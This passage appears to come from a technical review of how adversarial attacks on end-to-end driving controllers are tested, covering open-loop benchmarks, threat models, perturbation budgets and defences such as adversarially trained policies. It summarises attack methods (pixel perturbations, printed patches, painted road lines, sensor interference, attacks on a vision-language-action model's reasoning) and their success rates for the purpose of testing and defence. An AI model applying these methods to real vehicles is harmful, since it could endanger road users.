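$NC$ is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object and 1 otherwise. $DAC$ is 0 if the car leaves the road. $EP$ is the car's progress as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve. $TTC$ drops from 1 to 0 if the car comes too close to a collision, and $C$ does the same if the ride is too rough. An otherwise faultless plan with $EP = 0.8$ scores $11/12 \approx 0.92$, even if it passes an obstacle on the opposite side from the human driver.

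The benchmark also leaves out scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. That strategy scores 79% on the full dataset and 22% on the remaining scenes. A network without sensor data reaches 65.6%, while the models that use cameras score about 84%, so a model can no longer do as well by ignoring the cameras.

*NAVSIM* compared this score with closed-loop results in nuPlan for 151 planners, 37 of them rule-based and 114 learned. Within each of the five types of planner, the score predicted closed-loop performance better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. The agreement was closer when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as expected if errors compound. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with end-to-end models, where the correlation fell sharply once the simulation ran for longer than the path the model had planned.

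### Adding views from off the path

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a test of recovery. The first stage works much as in *NAVSIM*, except that the other vehicles react. For the second stage, the team prepared synthetic camera images in advance using Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions so that it can be rendered from new positions. These positions lie around the point the human driver reached after 4 seconds, up to 2 metres to either side and at various distances along the road.

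The model plans again from each of these positions, and each plan gets a score $s_2^i$. Positions close to where the model's own first plan ended count for more:

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat w^i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s_1$ is the first-stage score, $\hat x$ is the end of the first plan, $x^i$ is the starting point of view $i$ and the weights $\hat w^i$ add up to 1. As an invented example, take three views that start 0.1, 0.5 and 1 metre from the end of the plan. With the default $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, their weights are 76%, 23% and 0.5%. If the model scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0 from them, the second-stage score is 0.78. Failing completely from the farthest position costs it almost nothing, because it was unlikely to end up there.

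Across 83 planners (37 rule-based and 46 learned), this score had a correlation of 0.89 with nuPlan's closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for the first stage alone. Each scenario took about 13 runs of the planner instead of 80.

Both correlations probably overstate how well the method works. *NAVSIM*'s formula reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so the two tests score planners on nearly the same things. The planners in both studies also received the true positions of other road users from the simulator, so neither correlation shows how well the method works for controllers that rely on cameras.

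Cao and colleagues ran one camera-based model, LTF, on the synthetic images. It scored 62.3 on real images, 61.0 on synthetic images from the same positions and 44.2 on synthetic images from the shifted positions. Most of the loss therefore came from being off the human driver's path, not from flaws in the images.

### What eight published methods can support

Wang and colleagues asked whether *NAVSIM* scores also predict results in a different simulator. They collected published results for 15 methods, eight of which had both a *NAVSIM* score and a Bench2Drive driving score.

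| Method | *NAVSIM* score | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 |

The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the methods, is 0.90, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Three of the 28 possible pairs are in the wrong order on *NAVSIM*. SafeDrive is ahead of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt there but behind them in closed loop, and DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 also swap places.

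Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score across seven methods. A useful error measure would have a correlation close to −1. The values in their table give −0.14, or +0.37 if one method, TCP, is left out, which would mean that models with larger path errors tend to drive better. Seven methods are too few to establish even the direction of the relationship.

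Eight methods are enough to show that the *NAVSIM* score carries some information about closed-loop driving, but the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. All three inversions are among the five methods with the highest *NAVSIM* scores, and the correlation for those five alone is 0.6. The score is better at separating old, weak models from recent, strong ones than at separating the leaders, and developers usually need to compare the leaders. The methods also differ in their sensors, network size and training data, and most of the driving scores come from single runs. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues show that Bench2Drive's scoring also has flaws.

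Wang and colleagues' explanation for SafeDrive's drop is doubtful. They say SafeDrive is too cautious and Bench2Drive penalizes it for driving too slowly. But the Bench2Drive protocol leaves the speed check out of the driving score, as they note themselves. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the protocol the same way. SafeDrive also has a higher progress subscore (84.3) than the two methods that overtook it (82.3 and 81.8).

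For safety testing, the subscores are more worrying than the inversions. The progress subscore had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, but the collision subscore's correlation was only 0.45, partly because every method scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it. An open-loop collision score that varies this little is not much help in identifying the safer controller.

### Giving more weight to uncertain moments

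Aich and colleagues suspected that closed-loop failures begin at moments when the network is unsure. They ran the network several times on each recorded frame, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. Their metric gives more weight to errors in frames where the variation is large:

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_t \beta_t \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\gamma}\, L_t(i).$$

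Here $u_i$ is the variance of the outputs for frame $i$, $L_t(i)$ is an ordinary error such as the squared difference from the expert's steering, $\gamma$ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the $\beta_t$ are tuned weights.

The metric was tested on 82 variants of TransFuser, a model that combines cameras and lidar, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.69, against about 0.61 for the best earlier metric. Two of the measures that had done well in Codevilla's simpler test had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56. Using several separately trained networks to measure uncertainty raised the new metric's correlation to 0.80.

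A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in driving scores unexplained. The 82 variants are also not independent, because many are the same network saved at different points in training or run with 10% to 30% of its units switched off. If the team tuned the weights $\beta_t$ on the same variants, the correlation would also be higher than on new models.

*NAVSIM*'s score did worse in this experiment than in nuPlan, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.90 that Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that published methods differ widely in quality, while variants of a single model differ in subtler ways that may not show up in a four-second plan.

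The team also tried the metric on small physical vehicles. In short indoor tests with traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing the road, the uncertainty-weighted error correlated best with every closed-loop measure. On longer outdoor routes with a remote-controlled car, it correlated best with success rate, but the unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

### From ordinary driving to attacks

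All these studies correlate scores across controllers in undisturbed driving. Someone testing an attack needs to know whether, for a single controller, the disturbances that most change its plans on recorded data also cause the most crashes. A high correlation across controllers does not imply a high correlation across disturbances. In the stop-sign experiments, overall success on recorded images was a poor guide to which attack would make the car run the sign.

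The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested three end-to-end models in closed loop, each with and without a correction method that adjusts its plans during the drive. The six versions ranked in the same order in ordinary reactive traffic and in adversarial traffic, although the best one scored 13 points lower in adversarial traffic and the worst only 4 points lower. This suggests that a ranking can stay the same in harder traffic. But both tests were closed-loop and used unaltered sensor data, so they don't show whether an open-loop ranking would stay the same under an attack on the cameras.

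Uncertainty weighting could hide an attack. If an adversarial pattern makes the network confidently wrong, its outputs will vary little from run to run, and the metric will give the error a low weight.

### Where open-loop tests are useful

Open-loop tests work well for screening. A tester can run thousands of disturbances on recorded frames, find those that change the plan most and save the closed-loop runs for them. This screening will miss disturbances whose effect is small in each frame but builds up over time, so the tester should also run a random sample of the apparently harmless ones in the simulator.

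Recorded driving data can replace a closed-loop test in one case. The frames must come from the controller's own undisturbed drive, the disturbance must change none of the controller's outputs, and the controller and simulator must be deterministic. The disturbed drive is then identical to the undisturbed one, because the car never reaches a different position. The two drives are not guaranteed to match if the frames come from a human's drive or if the outputs change even slightly.

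Recorded data also helps testers find which part of a controller has failed, because they can hold everything else constant. Cao and colleagues separated the effect of synthetic images from that of a shifted position this way. A similar comparison could show whether fog makes a controller miss the car ahead or plan badly around a car it has detected.

An open-loop test cannot show whether the car recovers, whether a GPS rule overrides a bad plan, how long an attack must last or how other drivers respond. It can also make a serious failure look mild. If an attack makes a model plan to stand still on an open road, the plan can still score $7/12 \approx 0.58$ on *NAVSIM*, because the car has hit nothing and the ride is smooth. The score does not drop if another vehicle then hits the car from behind.

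Newer simulators combine recorded data with closed-loop testing. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests a driving model in AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, which reconstruct real scenes and render new camera images along whatever path the car takes. Testers can therefore use recorded scenes to study how a camera-based controller recovers from its own mistakes. In the AlpaSim tests, however, the other road users still repeat their recorded movements, which can cause false alarms.

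## Which attacker should a test assume?

A test result, whether open-loop or closed-loop, holds only for the attacker that the tester assumed. In their taxonomy, Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues sorted system-level attacks by the access each one requires. In 12 of the studies they list, the attacker changes the surroundings or interferes with a sensor from outside the vehicle. In six, the attacker changes a network's inputs inside the vehicle, and in three, the attacker tampers with the network through its training data (one study appears in both of these groups). Most of the studies assume white-box knowledge of the network but little knowledge of the rest of the car. Many don't state their threat model, so the reviewers had to infer it, and the attacker's knowledge was one of the points on which they disagreed most.

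How much a test result matters depends on the attacker the test assumes. If a line painted on the road makes a controller crash the car, anyone with paint could cause that crash. Far fewer people could cause a crash that requires breaking into the system and rewriting its camera images. But a controller that withstands such an intruder has passed a harder test than one that withstands painted lines.

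### An intruder in the car's computer

The attacker with the most access can tamper with the vehicle's internal systems. This could be someone who has installed malware, or a dishonest employee or supplier. In one study in the taxonomy, malware changes the output of the object detector and the tracker, so that the car reacts to a vehicle that seems to be moving into its lane. In another, the researchers changed the driving network's weights.

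An attacker who can change internal values directly can almost always cause an error. Such tests are still useful for tracing errors through the car. When Wong and colleagues replaced a network's output with a constant left turn, they learned that a GPS rule would stop the turn. But a crash in such a test gives very little information about how likely an attack is.

A more limited intruder can change only the camera images. The altered images can affect the car's driving only through the network, so the attack's success depends on how the network chooses a path.

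### Planners that choose from a list of paths

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) tests four planners that choose among candidate paths. Each planner's network converts camera images into features arranged like a map seen from above. A part called the scoring head then scores each candidate, and the planner returns the highest-scoring path. No fixed rule checks that path afterwards.

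Suppose that a safe path scores 0.62 and a dangerous one 0.58. If a disturbance lowers the first score by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.03, the planner switches to the dangerous path. The plan does not drift by a few centimetres but jumps to a different manoeuvre. If a disturbance of size $\Delta$ in the features can move any score by at most $L\Delta$, the switch is impossible as long as

$$\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{danger}} > 2L\Delta,$$

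where $\ell$ is a path's score. Bouzidi and colleagues go further and state that any disturbance beyond this threshold is enough to cause a switch. That does not follow, because an upper limit on how far scores can move shows only when a switch cannot happen. The case that these planners are exposed therefore rests on the experiments.

The Derail attack assumes that the attacker has full access to the planner's parameters and to the front camera's images. The attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 units out of 255, which is hard to see. The attack is designed to make the planner produce paths on which the car drives too fast, strays too far sideways or brakes abruptly.

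| Planner | Candidate paths | Score, clean → attacked | Drop in score | Plans with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 0.91 → 0.37 | 60% | 1.0% → 38.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 0.78 → 0.16 | 80% | 11.3% → 50.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 0.83 → 0.22 | 73% | 9.5% → 45.0% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 0.83 → 0.50 | 40% | 7.9% → 25.8% |

GTRS-Dense was the hardest target, even though its longer list contains more dangerous paths with scores close to the best one. It also has extra scoring heads that predict collisions and other hazards, but GTRS-Aug has them too and lost 73% of its score, so neither the list length nor the extra heads alone can explain the results.

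These results are open-loop because they come from the *NAVSIM* benchmark, where the planner never receives new images from where its plan takes the simulated car. The paper's appendix calls the scoring closed-loop because software moves the car along the plan. A collision rate of 50% therefore means half of the individual plans led to a collision. In a moving car, the planner would replace each plan within a fraction of a second, and it might correct the error or, under continued attack, repeat it.

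The attack's objective also resembles the benchmark's scoring formula, which penalizes collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable driving. Part of the drop in score therefore comes from discomfort. Under attack, 43% of GTRS-Dense's plans were uncomfortable and 26% led to a collision.

Computing a new disturbance took one to two seconds per image on an ordinary graphics card, which is too slow for a moving car. But a single disturbance computed in advance and added to every image still lowered scores by 28% to 76%, so the attacker does not need to compute a new one for each image.

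An attack that only pushed the internal features as far as possible from their normal values was much weaker. It lowered the scores of the three GTRS planners by 19% to 23% and left DiffusionDrive's unchanged, so a tester who tried only this attack would have concluded that DiffusionDrive was robust.

### Models that reason in words

Vision-language-action models plan a path and also write out their reasoning, which gives an attacker a second target. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on two such models, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5. Some attacks targeted the planned path, while others tried to slow the reasoning, suppress it or change its content.

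Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases against Alpamayo1 and 48% against Alpamayo1.5. Attacks on the content of the reasoning succeeded in 48% to 62% of cases against the older model and 40% to 44% against the newer one. Attacks meant to slow the reasoning succeeded less often, though they worked better on the newer model. No attack suppressed the reasoning completely. *ReasonBreak* suggests that the newer model's extra training with reinforcement learning made the content of its reasoning more robust but its length easier to manipulate.

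None of these figures is a crash rate. In a separate analysis, *ReasonBreak* found that successful attacks typically introduced new safety violations, but a model can give a false explanation and still drive correctly.

Many language-based models also drive too badly for an attack to make much difference. In *BENCH2ADVLM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran four of them in closed loop on the Bench2Drive routes. These models give driving instructions in words, which a second language model translated into steering, throttle and brake commands. Without any attack, success rates ranged from 2.7% to 13.0%, so no attack could lower them by more than 13 percentage points. Changing the translator alone cut one model's success rate from 10.0% to 2.7%. An attack on such a pair could therefore appear to succeed or fail because of the translator.

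### Sound and electromagnetic interference

Attackers can also disturb a sensor without entering the car's computer. They need suitable equipment close enough to the car, but no knowledge of the network. In the taxonomy's examples, one team used a laser to put a coloured stripe across a camera's view of a traffic light, and another used lasers to create false objects in lidar data.

Sahu and colleagues simulated two attacks of this kind in CARLA. In one, sound disturbs the motion sensor of a camera's image stabiliser and blurs the image. In the other, electromagnetic interference puts coloured strips across the image. Their third attack adds ghost objects to the digital image, which requires access to the camera feed but no knowledge of the driving network.

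Two agents, TransFuser and InterFuser, were tested on one 1,130-metre route with dense traffic. Without an attack, TransFuser earned a perfect driving score of 100. InterFuser scored 74.2 because it made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time.

| Attack | Agent | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | TransFuser | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Blur | InterFuser | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
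| Coloured strips, high severity | TransFuser | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Coloured strips, high severity | InterFuser | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |
| Ghost objects, larger budget | TransFuser | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Ghost objects, larger budget | InterFuser | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |

The headline result, a drop in score of up to 99%, comes from constant blur. Under that attack, TransFuser completed 65% of the route but collected penalties equivalent to about a dozen collisions with other vehicles. Its score under constant coloured strips was almost the same, 0.3, but this was because the car covered only about three metres. It committed no infractions.

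Other results are hard to explain as effects of the attack. Five of the 18 runs with coloured strips earned a perfect score, and three of those were by InterFuser, which scored lower without an attack. TransFuser earned a perfect score with strips in every fourth frame but drove badly with strips in every eleventh. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the strips cover something important at a critical moment, but chance is at least as good an explanation. The traffic was dense, and each score appears to come from a single run. A completed run scores 60 with one vehicle collision, 36 with two and 21.6 with three, so one or two chance collisions could account for large differences.

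The experiment supports the narrower claim that constant heavy blur on all the cameras makes both agents fail, even though the lidar still works. It does not support a ranking of the three attacks, or the claim that two disturbed frames per second are enough to make driving hazardous. It also does not show that a loudspeaker could blur a moving car's cameras this badly, because the team applied the blur in software. A camera without a stabiliser would not be vulnerable to this attack.

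### Paint and printed objects

Almost anyone can paint a road or put up a sign, but finding a pattern that makes the controller fail is difficult and may require a copy of the controller and a lot of computing.

*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment showing how an attacker could mislead a driving network without knowing its parameters. The team painted black lines on simulated roads in CARLA, which human drivers would take for skid marks. They attacked two end-to-end models that came with the simulator, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. After the car drove over each pattern, they measured how far its steering differed from normal and used the result to choose the next pattern. Each drive took 20 to 40 seconds. An exhaustive search over two lines would have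 taken about 45 days, so they used a statistical method that looks for promising patterns in about 1,000 drives.

Right turns were by far the most vulnerable. With the best measure of steering error, 95.2% of the 600 guided drives on a right turn ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on a straight road. None of the left-turn drives ended in a collision, but nearly all of them entered the opposite lane. Boloor and colleagues think the network responded to the lines as if they were the kerb or barrier usually visible in left turns. The search concentrated on patterns similar to those that had already worked, so these percentages don't measure the chance that a random skid mark causes a crash.

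The attacker's goal mattered as much as the location. The team also tried to make the car take a different turn at a junction without committing any infraction. This worked in at most 25.9% of attempts, and never when they tried to make a car turn left instead of going straight on. A controller that is easy to crash can therefore still be hard to redirect. The method still applies to current controllers, but the figures do not, because the models tested relied on a single camera and are long out of date.

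An attacker who can only alter objects on the road may still know the car's network. *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence* (Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker who cannot touch the car's data but can print a pattern on a stop sign and tilt or move the sign. This attacker has white-box knowledge of the detector, Faster R-CNN, because it is public. The car's defence compares the outputs of two detectors with a map of known stop signs and alerts the driver if they disagree.

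The team started with 100 simulated signs and then searched for 150 more steps, at about an hour per simulation, without finding a sign that defeated the defence. They treat the result as an estimate of how hard the attacker's task is. It does not prove that no such sign exists, and a better search might find one sooner. Some of the signs gave the same score with and without the defence, so a fixed test made up of those signs would have shown no benefit from it.

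Bouzidi and colleagues also tested a patch, pasted digitally onto the image of the nearest vehicle ahead. The patch was much less effective than their changes to the whole image. It raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%, and GTRS-DP's only from 9.3% to 10.7%. These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because the team designed each patch on the scenes of one recorded drive and tested it on the same scenes. A real attacker would have to design the patch before the drive.

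The attack success rate is less useful, because it counts any fall in the score as a success. By that measure, a patch of random noise succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases and the designed patch in 51% to 69%.

### Attacks designed on another model

Among optimised attacks, those designed on a public model require the least knowledge of the target controller, but the attacker still has to deliver the result, either as a printed object or through the camera feed.

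Bouzidi and colleagues designed a disturbance for each of their four planners and tested it on the other three. The disturbance designed for GTRS-DP lowered that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but it lowered the score of GTRS-Dense, which uses the same type of image-processing network, only from 0.86 to 0.78. Disturbances designed for the GTRS planners had almost no effect on DiffusionDrive, which has a different network and works with smaller images, and the reverse was also true. Printed signs designed using public detectors rarely fooled commercial cars either.

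When an attack designed on one network fails against another, that is weak evidence of robustness, because the failure may only show that the two networks differ. DiffusionDrive resisted attacks designed on GTRS planners but lost 60% of its score to an attack designed on DiffusionDrive itself. A successful transfer is much more informative because it shows that keeping the parameters secret would not have protected the car. Some of Boloor and colleagues' painted lines caused infractions with both of their models, although the models had learned to drive in different ways.

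### Is a white-box attack on the camera feed realistic?

Researchers disagree about tests like Derail, which give the attacker both the network's parameters and control of its camera images. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this attacker as the strongest that a defender should plan for. Parameters are also not always secret. The trained TransFuser and InterFuser networks are public, and a company that builds on a public detector makes its own system easier to attack.

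Sahu and colleagues call white-box access unrealistic. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues consider white-box attacks less realistic unless the model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute. Only four of their 21 studies used no white-box knowledge of the network.

A more basic objection is that an intruder who can rewrite the camera feed may also be able to send commands to the brakes and steering, and would then not need to fool a neural network. This objection holds even if the network's parameters are public, because knowing them does not give the attacker access to the car.

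The strength of the objection depends on how the car is built. If one computer handles both the images and the driving commands, and the intruder controls it, the objection is decisive. It is much weaker if the intruder controls only a camera or its software, because altering images may then be the only way to influence the steering. An intruder might also alter images to hide the attack, since investigators could mistake the crash for an ordinary error by the network. A tester who assumes such an intruder should therefore say what keeps them from reaching the controls directly.

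The defenders' argument about the worst case is also incomplete, because results for a strong attacker cover a weaker one only if the strong attacker can do everything the weaker one can. Derail can change every pixel, but each by only about 3% of the full range, while a printed patch can turn black into white, but only over a small area. A planner that withstands one may therefore fail against the other. In Bouzidi and colleagues' own results, GTRS-DP had the largest drop of the four planners under the digital attack (80%) and the smallest under the patch (2.9%).

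White-box digital attacks are a good way to find weaknesses and compare designs during development, but they predict poorly which controllers an attacker could crash using printed objects. To assess that risk, the tester should limit the attacker to printed objects while still allowing white-box knowledge, because a determined attacker may obtain a copy of the network.

| Attack model | Who could carry it out | What a success supports | What a failure supports |
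|---|---|---|---|
| Changing internal values or weights | An intruder who controls the driving computer | Errors in this component can reach the wheels | Other parts of the car can contain this error |
| Changing camera pixels, with white-box knowledge | An intruder with access to the camera feed and a copy of the network | A small change to the image can defeat the controller | The controller resists this attack within this budget, though perhaps not a printed patch |
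| Disturbing a sensor with sound or electromagnetic interference | Someone with suitable equipment near the car | The controller cannot cope with this damage to its data, if the equipment can really cause it | The controller tolerates this damage at the strength and timing tested |
| Painting the road or placing printed objects | Anyone who can reach the roadside and has a copy of the controller to design the pattern on | An outsider could cause this failure at this kind of location, if the real object looks as it did in simulation | Finding a working pattern takes more effort than the testers spent |
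| Transferring an attack from another model | Anyone with a public model and a way to deliver the attack | The two models share a weakness, and secret parameters do not protect the car | This attack does not carry over, but one designed on the controller itself still might |

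## How strong should the attack be?

After choosing an attacker, the tester needs to set a perturbation budget. With no limit, an attacker could replace every camera image with a grey rectangle and make any camera-based controller fail, while under a very tight limit almost any controller would pass. The budget covers at least five things: size per frame, share of frames, duration, area and number of queries.

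### The parts of a perturbation budget

For digital attacks, testers usually limit the size of the change with the maximum-change norm. If $\delta$ lists the changes to all the numbers in an image, the rule is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

so no single number may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A camera image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. With $\varepsilon = 8/255$, a grey pixel with the values (120, 120, 120) can end up anywhere between 112 and 128 in each colour. The norm doesn't limit how many values change, so in an image of 1600 × 900 pixels the attacker may alter all 4.3 million of them at once.

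The share of frames attacked and the duration of the attack are separate limits. An attack on every frame for five seconds alters as many images as an attack on every other frame for ten seconds, but the second attack gives the controller a clean image between altered ones.

Area matters for printed patterns, but a pattern with a fixed area in square metres covers more pixels as the camera gets closer. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a 1600 × 900 image, a patch one metre square covers 50 × 50 pixels at 20 metres, or 0.2% of the image. At 5 metres it covers 2.8%.

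An attacker makes one query each time it tries an input and observes the result. Black-box attacks on image classifiers can need more than 100,000 queries (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). If each query is a 30-second drive in a simulator, 100,000 queries take about 35 days. Boloor and colleagues stopped after about 1,000 drives in their painted-line attack.

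Attacks with the same five limits can still differ in strength. Bouzidi and colleagues cut DiffusionDrive's score by 60% with an attack called Derail, which had a limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Three other attacks with the same limit lowered the score by 0%, 16% and 34%. The one that reached 34% used the same optimisation method as Derail and differed only in the goal it optimised for. A claim that a planner "is robust at 8/255" should therefore also name the attack.

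### Small errors that persist

Suppose that an attack shifts a car's steering by a constant 0.5°, which a passenger would hardly notice. For a car with speed $v$, wheelbase $L$ and steering error $\theta$, the sideways acceleration is approximately

$$a = \frac{v^2 \tan\theta}{L} = \frac{10^2 \times 0.0087}{2.8} \approx 0.31 \text{ m/s}^2$$

at 10 m/s with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres. If the car has 0.8 metres of free space on each side of its lane, it crosses the line after

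$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8}{0.31}} \approx 2.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

Halving the error to 0.25° only delays this to 3.2 seconds, because the time depends on the square root of the error.

Now suppose that the error is still 0.5° in every frame, at 20 frames per second, but is equally likely to be left or right each time. The errors largely cancel, so the typical drift after 2.3 seconds is about 14 centimetres. Random errors would have to be nearly six times as large (2.9°) to produce a typical drift of 0.8 metres in that time. If a test limits only the size of the error per frame, the two disturbances count as equally strong.

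The calculation assumes that the controller does not correct its course, but a good controller would. A car that steers back towards the centre of its lane when it drifts may settle slightly to one side instead of leaving the lane. To push the car out, the attack has to hide the drift from the controller or overpower the correction.

The choice of measure can also hide this kind of failure. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) has a separate failure category for cars that leave the lane on a straight road because sideways error accumulates. It also measures steering jitter, the average change between consecutive steering commands. A constant error adds nothing to jitter, while the nearly harmless random error adds a lot. The study also measures distance from the normal path, which correctly ranks the constant error as worse.

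### Attacks on what a driving policy observes

Reinforcement-learning policies often receive a short list of numbers instead of images, so simulating a drive takes little compute and researchers can study the timing of an attack over thousands of drives. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard description of such attacks. At each step the true state of the world is $s$, but the policy receives a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$ and uses it to choose an action. The next state depends on that action and the true state $s$. For example, if a false GPS reading places a car one metre to the left of where it is, the car plans from the wrong position, but whether it hits a wall depends on its true position.

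In the smallest example, which has three states, the policy that performs best without an attack gets no reward under the worst attack, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected. Driving well in undisturbed conditions therefore doesn't show that a controller is robust.

*Less is More* (2024) applied such attacks to an unprotected left turn, in which the car must cross oncoming traffic at a junction without signals. It used the SUMO simulator, which models traffic flow without camera images. The attacker learned when to attack and which acceleration to provoke, then altered the policy's inputs accordingly. The table gives collision rates over 100 episodes of at most 30 steps.

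| Policy | No attack | Random target actions, 22–26 attacked steps | Learned attack at every step | Learned attack at 2–3 chosen steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% | 98% | 96% |
| SAC | 0% | 47% | 94% | 88% |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% | 100% | 94% |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% | 100% | 94% |

Two or three well-timed attacks caused almost as many collisions as an attack at every step, and far more than about 24 attacks with random goals did. A small error within a lane has to last to cause a collision, but a wrong acceleration at a junction can be enough if it comes when the car has to choose a gap. *Sharpening the Spear* (Fan, Lei and Chang, 2025) also describes the critical opportunities as rare and dependent on context. If a tester spreads a small number of attacks evenly over a drive, most will miss these opportunities.

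### A defence against rare, well-timed attacks

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, a training method for this threat. An attacker and a driver take turns training on the same kind of left turn. The attacker may alter the driver's inputs in at most 5 of the 30 steps and is rewarded only for collisions. The driver is rewarded for speed and penalized for collisions. Half of each training batch comes from attacked steps, which would otherwise be too rare to learn from. A constraint also discourages the driver from acting very differently on true and altered inputs.

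The driver controls only its acceleration. Its input is 26 numbers that describe its own motion and the six nearest vehicles. Wei and colleagues compared the driver with three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3), two methods with built-in safety terms (SAC_Lag and FNI) and one method trained against continuous attacks (DARRL). They report five training runs per method, with 500 test episodes each.

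| Collision rate | No attack | $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| SAC | 10.8% | 56.7% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| TD3 | 12.7% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| SAC_Lag | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| FNI | 0% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| DARRL | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% |
| **CARRL** | **0%** | **3.7%** | **4.4%** | **38.7%** |

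CARRL had the fewest collisions at every strength, and the gap is too large to be chance. But its collision rate jumps from 4.4% to 38.7% between the last two columns, so a test that stopped at 0.05 would have missed the point where the defence starts to fail. The physical size of a 0.05 change depends on how the software scales its inputs. If it scales the 200-metre observation range to 1, a change of 0.05 shifts a neighbouring car's observed position by 10 metres.

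CARRL also drives more slowly, averaging 11.0 m/s without an attack, 15% less than PPO. When Wei and colleagues removed the limit of five attacked steps, CARRL's collision rate was 26.8% lower than that of a version trained on continuous attacks, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If both figures are percentage points, the share of episodes that ended with neither a collision nor a completed turn was about 33 points higher for CARRL. It may therefore avoid some collisions under constant attack by not finishing the turn.

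The attack may also have been weaker than the budget allowed. It computed each change in 50 steps of $\varepsilon/50$, starting from zero, so it could reach the limit only if every step went in the same direction. More or larger steps might cause more collisions.

The reported spread between training runs is also suspiciously small, at 0.29 percentage points for CARRL when $\varepsilon = 0.07$. The paper treats such low figures as proof that the improvement is systematic. But with 500 independent episodes per run, even five equally good networks would show a spread of about 2.2 points by chance. The runs were probably not independent samples, and the true uncertainty is larger.

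Theory does not close the gap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that an attack can lower a policy's expected total reward by at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step, $D$ is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities under any permitted change, and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. With CARRL's $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $D$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$. No two policies can differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$ in total, so the formula guarantees something only if $D$ is below about 1%. CARRL's constraint is compatible with shifts of up to 22%, and it applies only on average. The evidence for its robustness is therefore the experiment, which covers one junction. Wei and colleagues varied the traffic density there, and CARRL kept its lead, but they tested no other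 manoeuvre and no controller that uses images.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Most optimised attacks follow the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input increases the error fastest. A defence can scramble the gradient without removing the harmful inputs. The standard attack then fails, and the defence looks strong. An attacker who knows about the scrambling can replace the gradient with an approximation, or design the attack on an undefended copy of the network.

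A robustness test needs an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one designed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one of very limited use. They apply an old principle of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except a replaceable key.

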